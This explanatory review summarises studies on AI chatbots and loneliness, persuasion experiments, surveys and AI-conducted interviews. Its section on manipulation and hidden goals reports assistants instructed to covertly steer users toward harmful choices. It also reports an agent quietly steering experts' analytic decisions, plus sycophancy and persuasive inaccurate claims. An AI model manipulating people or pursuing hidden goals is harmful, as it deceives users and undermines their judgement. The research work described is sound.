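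A French trial is a useful check because it added AI use instead of removing it. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked one group to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family, according to Osmonbekov's Fortune report, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026).

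Adding AI and removing it therefore gave consistent results on loneliness. The results on mood differed, perhaps because the French participants had personal conversations while the Americans mostly gave up practical help. The French trial was also much larger, with 12,365 people. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.05 standard deviations.

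Small trials can easily miss such effects. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Researchers found no overall effect on loneliness. But with 183 people, the difference would have to be about 0.4 standard deviations, before any adjustment for starting scores, for them to have the same chance of detecting it. The trial would probably have missed an effect as small as the one in the abstinence trial.

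The alternative to talking to a chatbot also matters. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes the university's trial with 296 new students. For two weeks, each texted another student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot worked no better than the journal.

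Short experiments can make chatbots look more helpful than longer ones do. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, describes one in which people felt less lonely after 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot, about as much as after talking to another person. Chatbot conversations can bring relief that evening but leave someone lonelier after a month if they replace time with friends. The French participants enjoyed their AI conversations even though they became lonelier.

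The French and MIT trials also asked some people to discuss personal matters with a chatbot when they might never have chosen to do so. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports on a 28-day ChatGPT trial with personal, impersonal and open topics. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations among people with personal prompts, compared with about 10% among those free to talk about anything. The trial also found that people's preferences about where to seek support changed even when they had not chosen to discuss personal matters with AI. Assigned conversations may therefore be a poor guide to how people respond when they seek out a chatbot's support, but they show that a product can create demand for such support.

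The MIT and AISI trials still seem to conflict on one point. Warmth increased attachment in the AISI trial, but in the MIT trial, users of the engaging voice were less dependent than text users. The engaging voice was probably no warmer than text, since ChatGPT gave empathetic replies in 47% of its text messages, 43% of its messages in the engaging voice and 29% in the neutral one. The trials also measured different outcomes, attachment in the AISI trial and dependence in the MIT trial. A person can be a little sad when a month of conversations ends and still not crave the chatbot. Average dependence in the MIT trial was only 1.45 out of 5 after the first week.

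### Dropout, self-report and many outcomes

Random assignment makes groups comparable at the start of a trial, but they may not stay comparable if different kinds of people drop out of each group.

| Trial | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 | 981 (39%) |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,996 | 1,820 (91%) |
| Zhao and colleagues, two-week group | 306 | 263 (86%) |
| Zhao and colleagues, one-day group | 319 | 237 (74%) |

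The AISI trial is the least vulnerable to bias from dropout, because few participants left and the dropout rate did not depend on which chatbot they had. The MIT trial lost more than three-fifths of its participants, partly because the team excluded people who skipped the daily task for three days in a row or did not keep to their assigned mode. Someone who found talking to ChatGPT upsetting might well have done either, and would then be missing from the results.

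In the abstinence trial, more people dropped out of the control group, perhaps because the bonus was $80 for giving up AI for two weeks but $5.71 for giving it up for a day. If contented people in the control group were especially likely to leave, those who remained would be lonelier, which would make abstinence look better than it was. The researchers found similar results when they adjusted for dropout, but such adjustments can only account for measured characteristics.

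All three trials relied heavily on people's own reports, and participants in the abstinence trial knew what they had given up. Two weeks after the ban ended, the two-week group reported using AI much less than the control group, but ChatGPT usage data from 326 participants showed no significant difference. People may have switched to other assistants, or there may have been too few records to reveal a real difference, but some may also have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Researchers have no comparable record for checking reports of loneliness.

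Measuring many outcomes also raises the risk of false positives. If researchers run 20 independent tests where no real effect exists, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Fang and colleagues tested dozens of links between people's traits and their outcomes, and found, for example, that people who heard a voice of the opposite gender ended up lonelier. The team presented these results as ideas for further research, and they are best read that way.

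Kirk and colleagues corrected most of their results for the number of tests. Zhao and colleagues corrected many of theirs, but not the main result on loneliness. They preregistered loneliness and emotional state as two separate predictions, which is a common reason for not correcting. Still, the strictest common correction for two tests would double the p-value from 0.028 to 0.056, just above the usual limit of 0.05. They also changed their main statistical method after preregistration, although an analysis closer to the original plan gave an effect of similar size. The result is worth taking seriously, but another team needs to repeat the trial.

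None of the three trials assigned people to a condition for longer than four weeks. Most longer studies have not used random assignment. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, but only 439 answered the follow-up survey about a year later. It linked sustained companionship with AI to lower wellbeing. 404 Media reported on another study that followed more than 2,000 people for a year and linked greater chatbot use to greater loneliness. In both cases, unhappy people may have been more likely to turn to chatbots, so these studies cannot establish whether chatbot use caused the differences, as a year-long randomised trial could.

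### Why trials miss rare harm

Suppose a chatbot causes a severe breakdown in 1 user in 1,000. A trial in which 1,000 people used it would have about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing no case, even if nobody dropped out and the harm appeared before the trial ended.

| People using the chatbot | Chance of no case if 1 in 1,000 is affected | Chance of no case if 1 in 10,000 is affected |
|---|---|---|
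| 300 | 74% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 82% |
| 6,000 | 0.2% | 55% |

Observing a breakdown during a trial also doesn't show that the chatbot caused it, because some people have breakdowns without using one. If 1 person in 1,000 would have a breakdown during the trial without a chatbot, and using one doubles that risk, researchers need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Each group would be almost four times the size of the whole French trial.

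Average scores would not show the harm either. If 1 user in 1,000 got worse by two standard deviations, a drastic change, the group's average would move by only 0.002 standard deviations. The confidence interval for emotional health in the AISI trial extended 0.05 in each direction, 25 times as far. A trial can therefore find no average effect even if a product seriously harms some of its users. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a chatbot with 800 million users would harm 800,000 people.

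Real trials are even less likely to include people in the middle of a crisis, because they are unlikely to sign up for a month of daily surveys. Clinical case reports can describe what happens to them.

### The ethics of exposing people to a suspected harm

In the AISI trial, Kirk and colleagues gave participants a chatbot that the researchers suspected could create an unhealthy attachment. Medical researchers usually justify such a risk by pointing to genuine uncertainty about which group will do better. Kirk and colleagues could reasonably claim this uncertainty, since earlier studies had linked AI companionship to both benefits and harms. Their participants also gave informed consent, which Facebook did not seek from users in its experiment on emotional posts.

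Another argument for the trial is that the public already faces the same risk. The typical AI model released in 2025 was almost as warm as the version that produced the most attachment. Companies do not ask users to consent to a warmer personality and rarely check on individual users a month later. A trial exposes a limited number of people to the risk under supervision and may protect many more.

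A trial like this can still harm participants. About 800 people received a warm version, and at one additional case for every 23 people, around 35 of them would have shown growing attachment and falling enjoyment because of it. These people had volunteered for a study, and most had not been looking for a companion.

An ethics committee approved the research. The AISI team gave participants educational material every week and held a final session to explain the study's aims and offer resources on relationships with AI. Participants could press a "Report Harm" button to end a conversation and alert the researchers, but they used it only for technical problems. Afterwards, 93% agreed that they had enjoyed the study. Neither result is strong evidence that participants were unharmed, because they could report only the harm they noticed, and in the trial attachment could grow as enjoyment faded.

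Asking people to give up AI avoids exposing them to anything new, but it can cause harm. Someone emotionally dependent on a chatbot will by definition suffer when they lose it. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which probably kept out many who would have found it hardest. This made the trial safer but its results less informative about dependent users. The same trade-off arises in trials that exclude people with a history of psychosis or suicidal thoughts.

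Frequent measurement can reduce the risk. Many drug trials have an independent board that can stop them early if one group is doing badly. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and dependence every week and monitored daily use for extreme levels, so a board could have acted on their data. The AISI trial tracked attachment weekly but measured emotional and social health only at the beginning and end, so a board could not have detected a decline in health in time to protect participants.

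## Experiments on persuasion and manipulation

Opinions can shift in 15 minutes, whereas loneliness and attachment change over weeks. Researchers can therefore run persuasion experiments on thousands of people and compare many models, arguments and human opponents.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Most persuasion experiments measure people's opinions, randomly assign them to a persuasive or a neutral conversation, and then measure their opinions again. Suppose average agreement rises from 50 to 62 out of 100 among people who heard the argument, and from 50 to 52 in a control group that chatted about recycling. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two changes, 10 points. Without the control group, researchers would have estimated the effect at 12 points, including a change that may have occurred just because people were asked twice.

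Hackenburg and colleagues used this design in their June 2026 comparison of AI systems with human persuaders, a joint project of the AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities. The study covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three of its four experiments measured opinions, and the fourth measured donations to charity. Participants typed messages to a partner without knowing whether it was a person or an AI system. In the opinion experiments, a persuasive conversation typically lasted 14 minutes.

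Many people took part more than once, and five conversations with the same easily swayed participant are not five independent pieces of evidence. The researchers therefore used a statistical model that accounts for differences in how easily participants are swayed and how effective persuaders are. It also adjusts for each participant's starting opinion, the issue and how many conversations the participant has already had.

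In each experiment, at most 5% of participants dropped out after meeting their partner. In two experiments, people talking to a human were more likely to drop out, but AI still outperformed humans even under pessimistic assumptions about the missing answers.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited several kinds of human opponent. They paid 132 ordinary online workers £12 an hour. They also held a three-week knockout tournament with 1,154 entrants to find talented amateurs, and brought back 87 of the best. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues for the experiment and earned £30 an hour while researching them. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour. They had typically held about 10,000 conversations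 each in their careers.

The top four in each of the three skilled groups won prizes of between £250 and £1,000. Tournament performers and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation. Someone exactly as persuasive as the AI would have earned a bonus of £15, and the debaters averaged about £8.50.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect compared with neutral chat (points) | AI's lead (points) |
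|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top tournament performers | 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims. However, their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could easily have been chance, and AI still led them by 4.1 points.

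The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length. The estimated difference was then 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without those limits, the AI had produced 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its conversations contained about 37 checkable claims at full speed and about 12 when restricted. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims changed opinions more. The researchers did not randomly vary the number of claims on its own, so other benefits of long messages may also have helped.

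The chat software may have exaggerated the AI system's lead over human persuaders. It blocked copying and pasting for everyone and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. These restrictions kept AI-generated text out of the human conversations, but a real campaigner could paste in prepared facts. The result also applies only to text conversations, where an AI system can deliver 294 words in a second, which it could not do face to face.

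Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, testing 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. They also found that models were more persuasive when told to pack their answers with information, while tailoring arguments to a person's attitudes and demographics made little difference. This is evidence against the fear, common since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, that AI would win people over by exploiting their personal data.

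The claims need not be true to persuade. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), a summary of those experiments, the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. In the contest with human persuaders, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

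### Signatures, donations and secrets

Participants can change a rating on a slider just to please a researcher, but signing a petition or giving away money takes more commitment. AISI's *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested whether models could persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the campaign. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

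Two experiments with a total of 14,779 UK adults compared persuasive conversations with neutral ones. The persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment (September 2025) and by 19.7 points in the second (March 2026). *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on AISI's research, gives an increase from about 21% to about 40%, which fits the second experiment but not the first.

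The second experiment also compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue changed their opinions the most but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points. A combined approach, in which the model could choose among all the techniques, increased them by 23.7 points. The other techniques included helping people plan when and how to act, and leading them through a series of small commitments.

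One likely reason for the difference is that opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Researchers who measured only opinions could therefore miss a chatbot that was very good at mobilising existing supporters. The lack of correlation between effects on opinion and on signing is less certain, because one experiment compared only 15 versions of the conversation and the other only eight.

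Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and asked whether they wanted to donate any of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead over them was clearer, at between 11 and 18 pence. However, giving away part of an unexpected £1 bonus is much easier than setting up a monthly payment.

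Someone committing fraud may need to get a secret out of a person more than to change their opinion. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models can work out information a person is withholding, based on a hidden-information game covering 5,060 conversations and 35 models. The result may not carry over to real fraud, because people would probably guard a bank password more carefully than a secret a researcher has given them.

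### Manipulation and hidden goals

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. Manipulation avoids that process by deceiving them. The distinction matters in practice because the EU's code of practice requires companies to assess harmful manipulation, not every kind of influence.

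Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, define manipulation slightly differently, as covert influence that serves a hidden objective, often by exploiting a person's biases or emotional weaknesses. An assistant that gives honest reasons for buying a product because the assistant's developer earns a commission is persuading people by Simon's definition, but may be manipulating them by Sabour and colleagues' definition.

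The experiment randomly assigned 233 people to one of three assistants. One tried to help the user, another was instructed to steer the user covertly towards a harmful choice, and a third had the same kind of hidden goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency. Each person considered three imaginary situations, either about money or about emotional problems such as a conflict with someone. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included buying a product that did not exist and, for emotional problems, blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the assistant.

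| Assistant | Money: switched to a harmful option | Money: switched to the best option | Emotional: switched to a harmful option | Emotional: switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract and results give different figures for the financial decisions, though both show a large gap between the assistants. The abstract gives 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal, while the results give 28.3% and 61.4%.

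The list of tactics made no significant difference to people's choices, but it did seem to make the manipulation easier to notice. In the money decisions, 28.9% of people mentioned signs of a hidden motive when their assistant used the tactics, compared with 13.2% when it had only the hidden goal. Even so, more than three-quarters of people in every group found their assistant helpful. Like the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, this suggests that counting tactics is a poor test of manipulation. A safety test that checks only for guilt trips and false urgency could pass an assistant that recommends the wrong product without using either.

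The experiment had no group that made the decisions without AI, so the gaps in the table combine the harm done by a bad adviser with the benefit of a good one. For the same reason, it is unclear why more than a quarter of people switched to a harmful purchase after talking to an assistant meant to help them.

The choices were hypothetical, and Sabour and colleagues decided which options were harmful. For instance, they counted venting one's feelings as a harmful way of coping, which some people would dispute. They also sensibly excluded people whose physical or mental health might make the study distressing, so the results may not apply to the people most at risk.

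### Influence on experts

People who use AI at work often assume that it does the routine tasks while they make the important decisions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) tested this assumption on 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what causes what.

Each specialist used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory service had raised farms' productivity, then recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or close it. In the analysis, they made four decisions, such as how to measure productivity, that each had two defensible answers.

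A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour for each of these decisions and for the final recommendation. The agent made the best honest case for that answer. According to KIberblick's German news report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* ("Experts follow the agent without noticing", 2026), the agent's instructions prohibited falsifying data and required it to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The specialists did not know that the agent had been told which answers to favour.

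On the four analytical decisions, the specialists chose the agent's favoured answer 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been about 50%, because a coin flip decided which answer it favoured, regardless of merit. Specialists were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an answer when the agent supported it (roughly 86%) than when the agent opposed it (14%).

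Some participants may have had no strong view and gone along with the agent. But those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed, so indifference is unlikely to be the full explanation.

The evidence on the final recommendation is weaker. Specialists were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent supported it, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each person made only one recommendation, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The agent may also have influenced the recommendation through the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations using only the answers the agent had favoured on those decisions, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

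After the task, more than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Some may have known that an argument came from the agent and not said so, because people asked to justify a statistical method naturally talk about the method. Still, a manager reading those explanations would have had little idea how much the agent had contributed.

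The specialists did not necessarily do poor work, since both answers to each question were defensible, and AI seems to have prevented many mistakes. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time also fell from 90 minutes to 65. A single analyst writing one report might reasonably accept the agent's preferences in exchange for fewer errors and faster work.

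The danger is greater when many analysts use the same model. If ten teams study a policy separately but all use an agent with the same preference, they may agree partly because of the agent, and a government will usually take agreement that looks independent as strong evidence. According to 凤凰网, the researchers warn that this could create a false consensus and weaken independent checks on AI safety. They suggest that agents give the strongest arguments for both answers, or ask for the user's view before offering their own.

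The study was small, and its authors registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started, according to KIberblick. Registering late gives less protection than full preregistration against choosing an analysis to suit the results, although an effect of 72 points is too large for such choices to explain much of it. The agent was also told to take a side. An ordinary agent may have weaker preferences or express them less forcefully, so the experiment does not measure how much agents already influence experts.

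Anthropic's agent made an honest case, but the specialists did not know that its opinion came from a coin flip. This would probably count as persuasion under Simon's definition, because the specialists could inspect and reject every reason. A person might still object to the outcome on learning how it came about, and checking whether each argument was honest would not reveal this problem.

### Laboratory effects and real audiences

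Participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, and the researchers paid them for it. A voter, however, can ignore a message from a campaign's chatbot or close it after one line. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them once you have it.

An AI system's overall effect on voters depends on how many people agree to use it, as well as on how persuasive it is. If a campaign invites voters to chat with an AI system, 2% accept, and the conversation moves those people by 10 points, the average effect across everyone invited is 0.2 points. Getting another 2% to accept would have the same effect as doubling the system's persuasiveness, and might well be easier.

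The researchers largely accept this point. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* acknowledges that paid participants give "a degree of captive attention" that AI may not get elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues write that long conversations like theirs would be hard to reproduce outside a paid study.

The effects also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people from the opinion experiments again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

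A lasting shift of 1.9 points from a 14-minute conversation is still notable. The shift is also hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, which would probably not last for months. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

There is little evidence of such effects outside experiments. The AI Security Institute said when it published the 76,977-person study in December 2025 that there was little sign of large-scale malicious AI persuasion. A year later, it listed reports of extremist groups using AI to recruit and of influence operations using it to write in many languages. These reports show that people are trying to influence others with AI, but not how often they succeed.

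The scarcity of evidence makes very large effects less likely, since a 10-point shift across an electorate would be hard to overlook. It does much less to rule out small effects, because outsiders cannot see private conversations and an election has no control group. A half-point shift could decide a close race without anyone being able to trace it to a chatbot.

The petition and donation experiments address part of the objection by showing that AI can change what people do as well as what they tell a researcher. The effect on signatures was similar to, and often larger than, those earlier studies found for methods such as face-to-face canvassing. But these participants were also paid to have the conversation, so the experiments do not resolve the problem of attention.

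Simon describes a study published in *Nature* in 2025 that took place during election campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland. It randomly assigned people to talk to an AI system that supported one of the leading candidates. These conversations changed people's preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, even though participants were also hearing about the candidates from the news, their friends and the campaigns. Because the researchers arranged the conversations, the study does not show whether people would choose to have them on their own.

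Zhongren Chen and colleagues, whose estimate Simon cites, account for voters' attention by including what a campaign pays to reach them. They estimate that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. On those figures, AI would make campaigning between a quarter and a half cheaper, which would help campaigns but hardly transform politics.

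The objection is weaker when people have already chosen to talk to an AI system. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, some of them to ask about politics, and nobody has to pay to get their attention. The companies that run the chatbots have the best opportunity to influence these users, whether they mean to or not. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such companies could sway a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The specialists in Anthropic's study were in a similar position to ordinary users, because they were listening to the agent to get their work done.

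Researchers could better test political persuasion by randomly choosing which voters to invite to chat, then comparing everyone they invited, including those who ignored the invitation, with everyone they did not. For assistants that people already use, a company could randomly vary how strongly the model expresses a preference and track what users decide. This experiment would raise a serious consent problem, as Facebook's did, because users who knew which preference the researchers were testing might respond differently.

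## Surveys and interviews

Researchers need surveys and interviews to find out how many people turn to a chatbot for comfort in ordinary life, and how those people think it affects them. Persuasion experiments provide little evidence on either question, because they measure the effects of conversations that researchers arranged.

### How many people use AI for emotional support

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes a survey of 2,028 people, chosen to match the UK census. In the previous year, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. About 8% did so weekly and 4%, or one in 25, did so daily. (The report's summary says "over a third", which is slightly too high.)

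With a sample of this size, chance could easily move the 33% by two percentage points either way. The daily figure represents about 80 people, and the true share could plausibly be between 3% and 5%. The broad category is a bigger problem. It could include both someone who once asked for advice after an argument and someone who talks to an AI partner every night, so the weekly and daily figures are more informative than the 33%.

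In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, 404 Media reported in November 2026. The match with the British figure is a coincidence, since the ages, countries and categories differ. Young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if the other roughly 7% had all used AI as a companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have had such a friendship.

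Larger surveys cannot separate cause from effect either. Harvard Kennedy School describes a survey of more than 20,000 American adults in which greater AI use was associated with more depression, anxiety and irritability. Florence Enock, who led a British survey for the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI*, called for research on when emotional support from AI complements human relationships and when it risks replacing them.

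How often people use AI is also a poor measure of emotional dependence, which involves distress when access is lost. The UK AI Security Institute therefore looked at how people reacted when the companion app Character.AI stopped working. It followed a Reddit community devoted to the app, with more than two million members. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly number. Many people described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. The posts are evidence that some users suffer when they lose access, but not of how common this distress is, because untroubled users had little reason to post.

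### Sampling the whole public

For a survey series called Anthropic Public Record, Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling company YouGov to question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. YouGov drew them from its online panel and set quotas in each state for age, gender, education, and race or ethnicity. It then weighted the answers. If graduates made up 40% of a sample but 35% of the population, for example, each graduate's answer would count as 0.875 of a response.

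The national margin of error was 0.6 percentage points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of about 0.4, but weighting makes estimates less precise because some people's answers count for more than others'. Weighting also cannot correct for every difference between panel members and the public. People who join online panels are comfortable using the internet, and they may feel differently about AI from people of the same age and education who are not.

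Respondents saw a list of 20 possible harms, picked those that concerned them and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic used a broad definition of worry, counting anyone who chose "somewhat worried" or above, and found that 64% worried about job losses, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation.

Worry about dependence was a poor predictor of actual dependence. About a fifth of people who worried about it said that losing AI tomorrow would significantly disrupt their lives, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. These figures suggest that roughly a quarter of Americans would feel significant disruption, less than half the share who fear dependence. Disruption is not the same as distress, since an accountant who loses a useful tool may only be annoyed.

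### Interviews conducted by AI

A questionnaire can only offer the answers its designers thought of. Interviews let researchers ask people what they mean, but interviewing thousands of people takes years. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes an attempt to avoid this tradeoff by having Claude conduct the interviews.

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part in an interview, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did, in 70 languages. One participant published a transcript in *Anthropic Research Subject #80,508*, in which Claude introduces itself as an AI interviewer and says the conversation will take 10 to 15 minutes. At that length, one person working full-time would have needed roughly seven to eleven years to do all the interviews.

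Researchers wrote a fixed set of questions, and Claude adapted its follow-up questions to each person's replies. Claude asked what AI would do for people if they "could wave a magic wand", whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and whether AI could develop in ways contrary to their hopes or values. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, but explained in response to follow-up questions that they really wanted more time with their families.

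Claude also coded the transcripts, which means sorting the answers into categories. It gave each person one main hope but as many concerns as they had raised, an average of 2.3. The most common were:

| Main hope | Share | Concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better or more meaningful work | 18.8% | Unreliable answers | 26.7% |
| Personal growth or wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
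| Help with organising life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| More free time | 11.1% | Loss of thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Weak laws and oversight | 14.7% |

Another 11.2% worried about isolation, compulsive use or other harm to wellbeing, and 10.8% about sycophancy. One American said Claude had reinforced an inaccurate view of their family's problems.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. In the Public Record survey, 56% worried about people losing the ability to think for themselves, compared with 16.3% in the interviews. The studies covered different people, but one likely reason for the gap is that the survey listed the worry, while interviewees had to think of it themselves. Coding also affected how often unreliability came up, which was in 27% of interviews when Claude classified people's answers to the question about concerns and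 in 37% when it looked for the subject anywhere in the conversation.

#### Hope and fear in the same person

Anthropic also examined whether people who valued a benefit feared the matching harm. About 16% of participants discussed emotional support as a benefit and 12% discussed emotional dependence as a harm. People who valued the support were three times as likely to fear the dependence. A survey question that made people choose between "good for me" and "bad for me" would hide this overlap.

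The interview may have encouraged such pairs, since it asked people for their hopes and then for what might go against them. Anthropic replies that this should have affected every subject equally, whereas the strength of the link varied from 1.6 to 3.0 times. That argument is only partly convincing, because the effect could well be stronger for personal subjects than for economic ones. Someone who has just spent five minutes talking about loneliness, for example, is likely to think of a related danger.

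People's fears were also less often based on experience than their hopes. Of those who mentioned AI's benefits for learning, 91% had seen them first-hand, compared with 46% of those who worried about losing thinking skills. Teachers were especially likely to have seen such a loss, but Anthropic presumes they saw it in their students, so "first-hand" includes accounts of other people, who might describe themselves differently.

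#### Who agreed to talk

The participants all used Claude and were willing to spend ten minutes or more discussing it. Kirchner's *AI Use*, a report for the German technology site heise online, noted that this probably explains why they saw more advantages than disadvantages, although they did at least know the technology. People who had tried Claude and given up on it, or who were too unwell to take part, were much less likely to answer.

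The Public Record survey gives some idea of the bias, because it included people who do not use AI. Among Americans who used AI at work every day, 46% worried about cognitive dependency, against 62% of those who never used it at work. Some 54% of the daily users worried about job losses, against 70% of people who did not use AI at all. A study limited to keen users would therefore understate public concern. Interviewing another 80,000 of them would not correct this, because a bigger sample reduces only the error due to chance.

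The interviewer was a version of Claude, the product under discussion. A South Korean participant described a strained friendship and said that before losing the friend, "I talked more with you", meaning Claude. Some people may speak more freely to software that will not judge them. Others may be more polite about Claude because they are speaking to it.

### Anthropic's wellbeing study

In December 2026 Anthropic published *Wellbeing and AI use*, a study that compared users' answers about their wellbeing with records of how they used Claude. The study reports that wellbeing was generally more closely linked to how people approached AI than to how much they used it. 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* ("Has AI made your life better?", 2026), a Chinese news report, covers the 47-page study in detail.

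Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September. It measured life satisfaction, capability (how able people feel), self-knowledge (how well they know their own views and reasons) and relationships. In March, 70% said their lives were going well or very well, about the same share as in an international survey of the general public. Relationships were the weakest area, with 60% rating them positively.

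Combining surveys with usage records allows comparisons that neither source supports alone. In the spring, for instance, 8% of women's conversations with Claude contained clearly sycophantic replies, compared with 2.6% of men's, partly because women and men used Claude for different things. By September the figures had fallen to 1% for women and 0.5% for men.

#### Deliberate use

Anthropic scored people on "intentionality", meaning how far they used AI by choice and felt in control of their use. In March, 86% said their use was a considered choice and 76% felt able to control it, but 38% sometimes used AI out of habit rather than need. The average score rose with age, from 3.54 out of 5 among people aged 18–24 to 4.50 among those 65 and over.

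People with higher scores also tended to report better wellbeing. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other can account for statistically:

| Wellbeing measure | Correlation with deliberate use | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | 13% |
| Relationships | 0.29 | 8% |
| Capability | 0.21 | 4% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 3% |

These links are modest, and even the strongest accounts for only 13% of the variation. When the researchers adjusted for some people's tendency to rate everything highly, the links with self-knowledge and relationships stayed fairly clear, while the other two weakened. The link with self-knowledge may be the strongest partly because the questions overlap. Someone who says they use AI as a considered choice will probably also say they rely on their own judgement, which was one of the self-knowledge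 questions.

By contrast, time spent on Claude.ai, days active and number of conversations had almost no relationship with any of the four measures. Heavy users of Claude Code were slightly more satisfied with life, but higher incomes might explain both their heavy use and their satisfaction. The heaviest 1% of users did not report significantly lower wellbeing either, though that group was only about 22 of the 2,192 people.

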